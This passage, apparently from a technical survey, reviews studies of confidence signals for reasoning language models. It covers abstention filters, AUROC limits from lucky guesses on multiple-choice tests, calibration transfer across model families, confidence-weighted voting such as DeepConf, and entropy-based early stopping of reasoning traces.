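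Part of that lead comes from voting among three samples, which raised accuracy by 3.0 points before the system declined to answer anything. Declining added another 4.6 points. Trace length gained less than the monotone test at this coverage, but their error rates were nearly equal when Zhao averaged them over all levels of coverage (0.310 and 0.311).

Cochran's filter, which uses rises in entropy and final agreement, accepted answers from Qwen2.5-7B that were wrong less often than those the monotone test accepted. The error rate was 1.4 percentage points lower on GSM8K (interval 0.3 to 2.8) and 15.5 points lower on MATH-500 (2.7 to 31.3). Cochran trained the filter on 60% of the problems and tested it on the rest. It accepted only 11% of the MATH-500 test answers, or about 22, so the 15.5-point difference amounts to three or four fewer mistakes.

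The reductions were 4.2 and 14.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.9 and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. Neither Mistral-7B reduction was statistically reliable. Cochran compared the filter only with the monotone test, so these results don't show whether counting the rises improves on using agreement alone.

Coarse signals also make it hard to control coverage, the share of problems answered. Agreement among five completions has only six possible values, so many answers tie. Cochran's original program accepted whole groups of tied answers at its threshold, and in one case answered 87.3% of the problems instead of the intended 59.3%. Cochran had to break ties at random to make the comparison fair.

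Pandey and colleagues' two-stage system accepts every trace without hedging words, then scores the rest to decide which to accept. Across seven models and three benchmarks, it answered 71% of questions and got 90% of those right. Since about 80% of all answers were right, it declined roughly 13 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions. That is a good trade if mistakes have serious consequences or a person can easily take over, but a poor one if declining a question is nearly as bad as answering it wrongly.

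### The limit set by lucky guesses

Althoubi derives the limit that lucky guesses put on AUROC in multiple-choice tests from the share K of questions to which the model knows the answer. If it guesses on the rest with a chance c of being right, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

An ideal signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one but ranks lucky guesses no better than chance. Its AUROC is

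limit = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, a is 0.386 and c is 0.25, so K is 0.18 and 53% of the model's right answers were lucky. This gives the AUROC limit of 0.735 mentioned earlier. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less poor against that limit than against 1.

Luck limits how much abstaining can improve accuracy in the same way. If an ideal signal selected half of the questions for this model to answer, they would include the 18% of all questions that it knows and another 32% on which it would guess. Its accuracy on the selected half would be only 52%.

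The calculated limit depends on the assumption that models guess at random when they don't know the answer. If a model often picks a tempting wrong option instead, fewer of its right answers are luck, and a good signal could exceed the limit. In Althoubi's 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, agreement stayed at least 0.094 below the limit.

### Using a threshold on another model

The rule for abstaining needs a probability, which requires fitting a curve that converts the signal into a success rate. Althoubi tested whether such a fit carries over between model families. Althoubi trained one classifier per family to combine six signals on MATH-500, then applied each classifier to all three families on the other four benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the ECE.

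| Fitted on | Used on Gemma-3 | Used on Olmo-3 | Used on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

Classifiers mostly still rank answers well when used on a different model family from the one they were fitted on. AUROC falls by at most 0.033, except when the classifier fitted on Gemma-3 is used on Qwen3. Calibration transfers less reliably. The classifier fitted on Gemma-3 still ranks Olmo-3's answers well, but its predicted success rates are off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the classifier fitted on Olmo-3. A threshold of 0.8 on the predicted success rate would then accept a very different set of answers from the one intended.

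Calibration sometimes carries over to a new model. The classifier fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. But a user can't tell whether calibration has carried over without checking some of the new model's answers, and those answers could be used to fit a new calibration curve.

### Voting

Althoubi also tested whether weighting votes by confidence improves on a plain majority vote among the same eight samples. The study tried seven weightings on eight models and five benchmarks. Six used one signal each, from six different families, and the seventh used a trained combination of all six. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

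The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 cases, so most of the tests had too few differences to detect anything, and their p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. The agreement rate is more informative, because it shows that weighting rarely changed the result. When the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time, so the weights did contain some information. The average improvement was 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME.

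Voting also has limited room for improvement. The plain vote is nearly always right when most samples are right, and no weighting can help when none are. Averaged over the benchmarks, the Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their samples right on only 13.6% of problems with reasoning on, compared with 36.9% with reasoning off.

Fu and colleagues report much larger gains for DeepConf, which scores a trace by the model's confidence in its tokens. They used 512 traces per problem. Weighting votes by average confidence again made little difference, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the plain vote in all 14 combinations of model and test. Accuracy changed much more when they kept only the most confident 10% of traces, about 51, before voting. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they measured confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.

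| Test | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +6.6 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | +0.1 | −2.1 | +2.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | +14.3 | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +1.5 | +0.3 | not reported |

The difference between filtering and weighting therefore explains much of the conflict, since Althoubi tested only weighting. Model size does not seem to explain it. The smallest of the three models gained 5.5 points on average, and the other two gained about half a point.

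These averages are also uncertain. The first four tests are competitions with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and most of the changes are about that size or smaller. Fu and colleagues repeated each measurement 64 times, but they drew the traces from the same pool and used the same few problems. Their most striking result is 99.9% on AIME 2025, against 97.0% for the plain vote, a difference of less than one problem.

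The number of samples probably matters too. Keeping 10% of 512 traces leaves about 51 to vote, but keeping 10% of 16 leaves one or two. Mallappa had up to 16 answered traces per problem and tried filters that kept between 6% and 75% of them. No score consistently improved on the full vote. Accuracy with the filters ranged from 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH-500, where the full vote got 92.0%, and from 87.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, where the full vote got 91.0%.

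On MATH-500, a perfect filter could have raised accuracy by only half a point, because at least one trace was right on only 92.5% of the problems. On GSM8K, at least one trace was right on 98.0% of the problems, so the filters had more room to improve accuracy. Running the same model on the same problems with 16 and with 512 traces would show how much of the remaining conflict comes from sample size.

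Chen and colleagues select traces by the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose predictions settle in late layers. They start 48 traces, compute the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, finish the half with the highest ratios and take a plain vote. Accuracy on four tests was 0 to 2.0 points higher for GPT-OSS-120B, and 0 to 3.4 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, than with a vote among all 48 traces. The method used about half as many tokens.

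Finishing any 24 of the 48 traces would save about half the tokens, so the saving is no evidence for the ratio. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 randomly chosen traces, which would use about the same number of tokens and might do nearly as well as a vote among all 48. It does include a vote among the half with the highest Self-Certainty. For GPT-OSS-120B, that vote did worse than the full vote on three of the four tests, so the choice of traces can matter.

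The gains from the ratio are small compared with an inconsistency in the paper's baseline. The full vote for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 has an accuracy of 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another. Oddly, ratios from the first 50 tokens also worked as well as ratios from the whole trace (94.7% and 94.0%). A trace has barely begun by then, so the ratio may partly reflect how the trace opens rather than how the reasoning develops.

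### Abandoning weak traces

A system that samples many traces could save tokens by abandoning unpromising ones early. Mallappa simulated this on completed traces. For each problem, four full traces established the normal level of token confidence, and a detector monitored the other 12. The simulation counted the tokens an abandoned trace had already used but excluded its answer from the vote.

One detector stopped a trace when its average confidence over recent tokens fell below a threshold, as DeepConf does. Another was CUSUM, a classical method for finding a lasting drop in a noisy series:

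Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how far the confidence at token t lies above normal, in standard deviations, and κ sets the smallest drop that counts. The trace stops when S exceeds a limit. With κ = 0.5, two tokens with confidence one standard deviation below normal raise S from 0 to 1.0, and a third token with confidence one standard deviation above normal brings it back to 0. S therefore builds up during a long decline in confidence and is little affected by brief dips.

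Neither detector beat sampling fewer traces. At half the full compute on MATH-500, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, while the better detector gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 40% to 70% of the full compute. Mallappa notes that the study can't resolve differences below about one point, so it is better evidence that the detectors don't help than that they do harm. A fixed token limit did much worse than either detector because it removed long traces that would have reached the right answer.

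Fu and colleagues report that DeepConf saved 44% to 85% of tokens when set to keep the top 10% of traces, with accuracy changes between −0.9 and +7.8 points. But DeepConf also stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote favours one answer, while the plain vote it is compared with always uses 512 traces. Stopping at agreement can save many tokens without any confidence signal. When Zhao simulated this kind of stopping on the 300 GSM8K problems, it used an average of 2.35 traces and 674 tokens. Its accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 65.3% for a fixed five samples, which used twice the compute.

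### Ending a trace when the answer has settled

Stopping a single trace early is easier because, as with exits from looped models, the rule only has to detect that continuing would not change the answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, try out an ending after every paragraph of a trace. They insert the marker that closes the reasoning and measure the token entropy E at the next position, which takes about as much computation as generating one token. They then update a running mean M and a running variance V:

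M ← (1 − α)M + αE

V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)²

With α = 0.2, roughly the last five measurements count. The trace ends when V falls below a threshold, which happens once the entropy stops changing, even if it is still high. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, this rule used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than setting the same fixed limit for every question, without losing accuracy.

The reported savings on GPQA-Diamond cover only problems that the model eventually solved. On many others, the entropy never settled and the model used its whole budget. Savings on a realistic mix of questions would therefore be smaller, although entropy that never settles is also a reason to doubt the answer.

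Other methods track the answer directly. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) reports that stopping when the answer no longer changes used fewer tokens without reducing accuracy on GSM8K and on NQ, a set of factual questions. Some full traces reached a correct answer and then changed it, so stopping sooner can improve accuracy.

*interwhen* (2026) compared its own stable-answer rule with EAT and with DEER, which stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. The stable-answer rule saved tokens in every combination of five benchmarks and three models, though sometimes as little as 2.4%. EAT often saved almost nothing, and DEER sometimes lowered accuracy. The reported figure for each method is the largest saving found over many settings without a loss of accuracy, so someone who must choose a setting in advance can expect to save less.

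Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, report that using a threshold on token entropy reduced computation by 25% to 50% without changing accuracy. The right threshold differed between models, but a few examples were enough to set it. They found no usable relation between entropy and correctness in Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

Training can improve the stopping rule. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used probes on the model's internal vectors and saved 500 to 900 tokens per question, often with a loss of 1% to 5% in accuracy. A general probe did about as well as probes trained for each task, so this kind of signal may transfer between tasks better than confidence thresholds transfer between models.

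*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trained the model to produce its closing marker once its answer was stable. On MATH-500, this cut Qwen3-4B's token use by 40% and its accuracy by half a point. The resulting stopping score predicts whether a correct answer will remain correct.

### What users of closed models can measure

The signals differ greatly in the access they require.

| Signal | What it requires |
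|---|---|
| Trace length | The number of reasoning tokens |
| Hedging words | The text of the trace |
| Verbalized confidence | A request for the model's confidence |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question |
| Answer entropy along a trace | Several completions of each partly finished trace |
| Token entropy, answer probability, DeepConf | Token probabilities |
| Settling layer, deep-thinking ratio, probes | Vectors from inside the model |

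Pandey and colleagues note that commercial reasoning models provide neither logits nor the probabilities of reasoning tokens. The last two rows are therefore unavailable to their users. Users can measure answer entropy along a trace only if the service lets them submit a partly written trace for the model to continue. They can still use verbalized confidence, agreement among samples and, if the provider reports it, the number of reasoning tokens. Hedging words are available only where the service displays the trace, and a summary may leave many out.

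A small open model can also compute the entropy for a closed model whose reasoning is readable. Wang and colleagues did this by running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own hardware and feeding it the visible reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stopping rule would have saved at least a minute on each of three AIME problems. At the time, they knew of no other closed model that gave users its full reasoning.

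Agreement among samples needs no such access, and it was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study. Using trace length requires only a set of reference traces to establish what counts as long.
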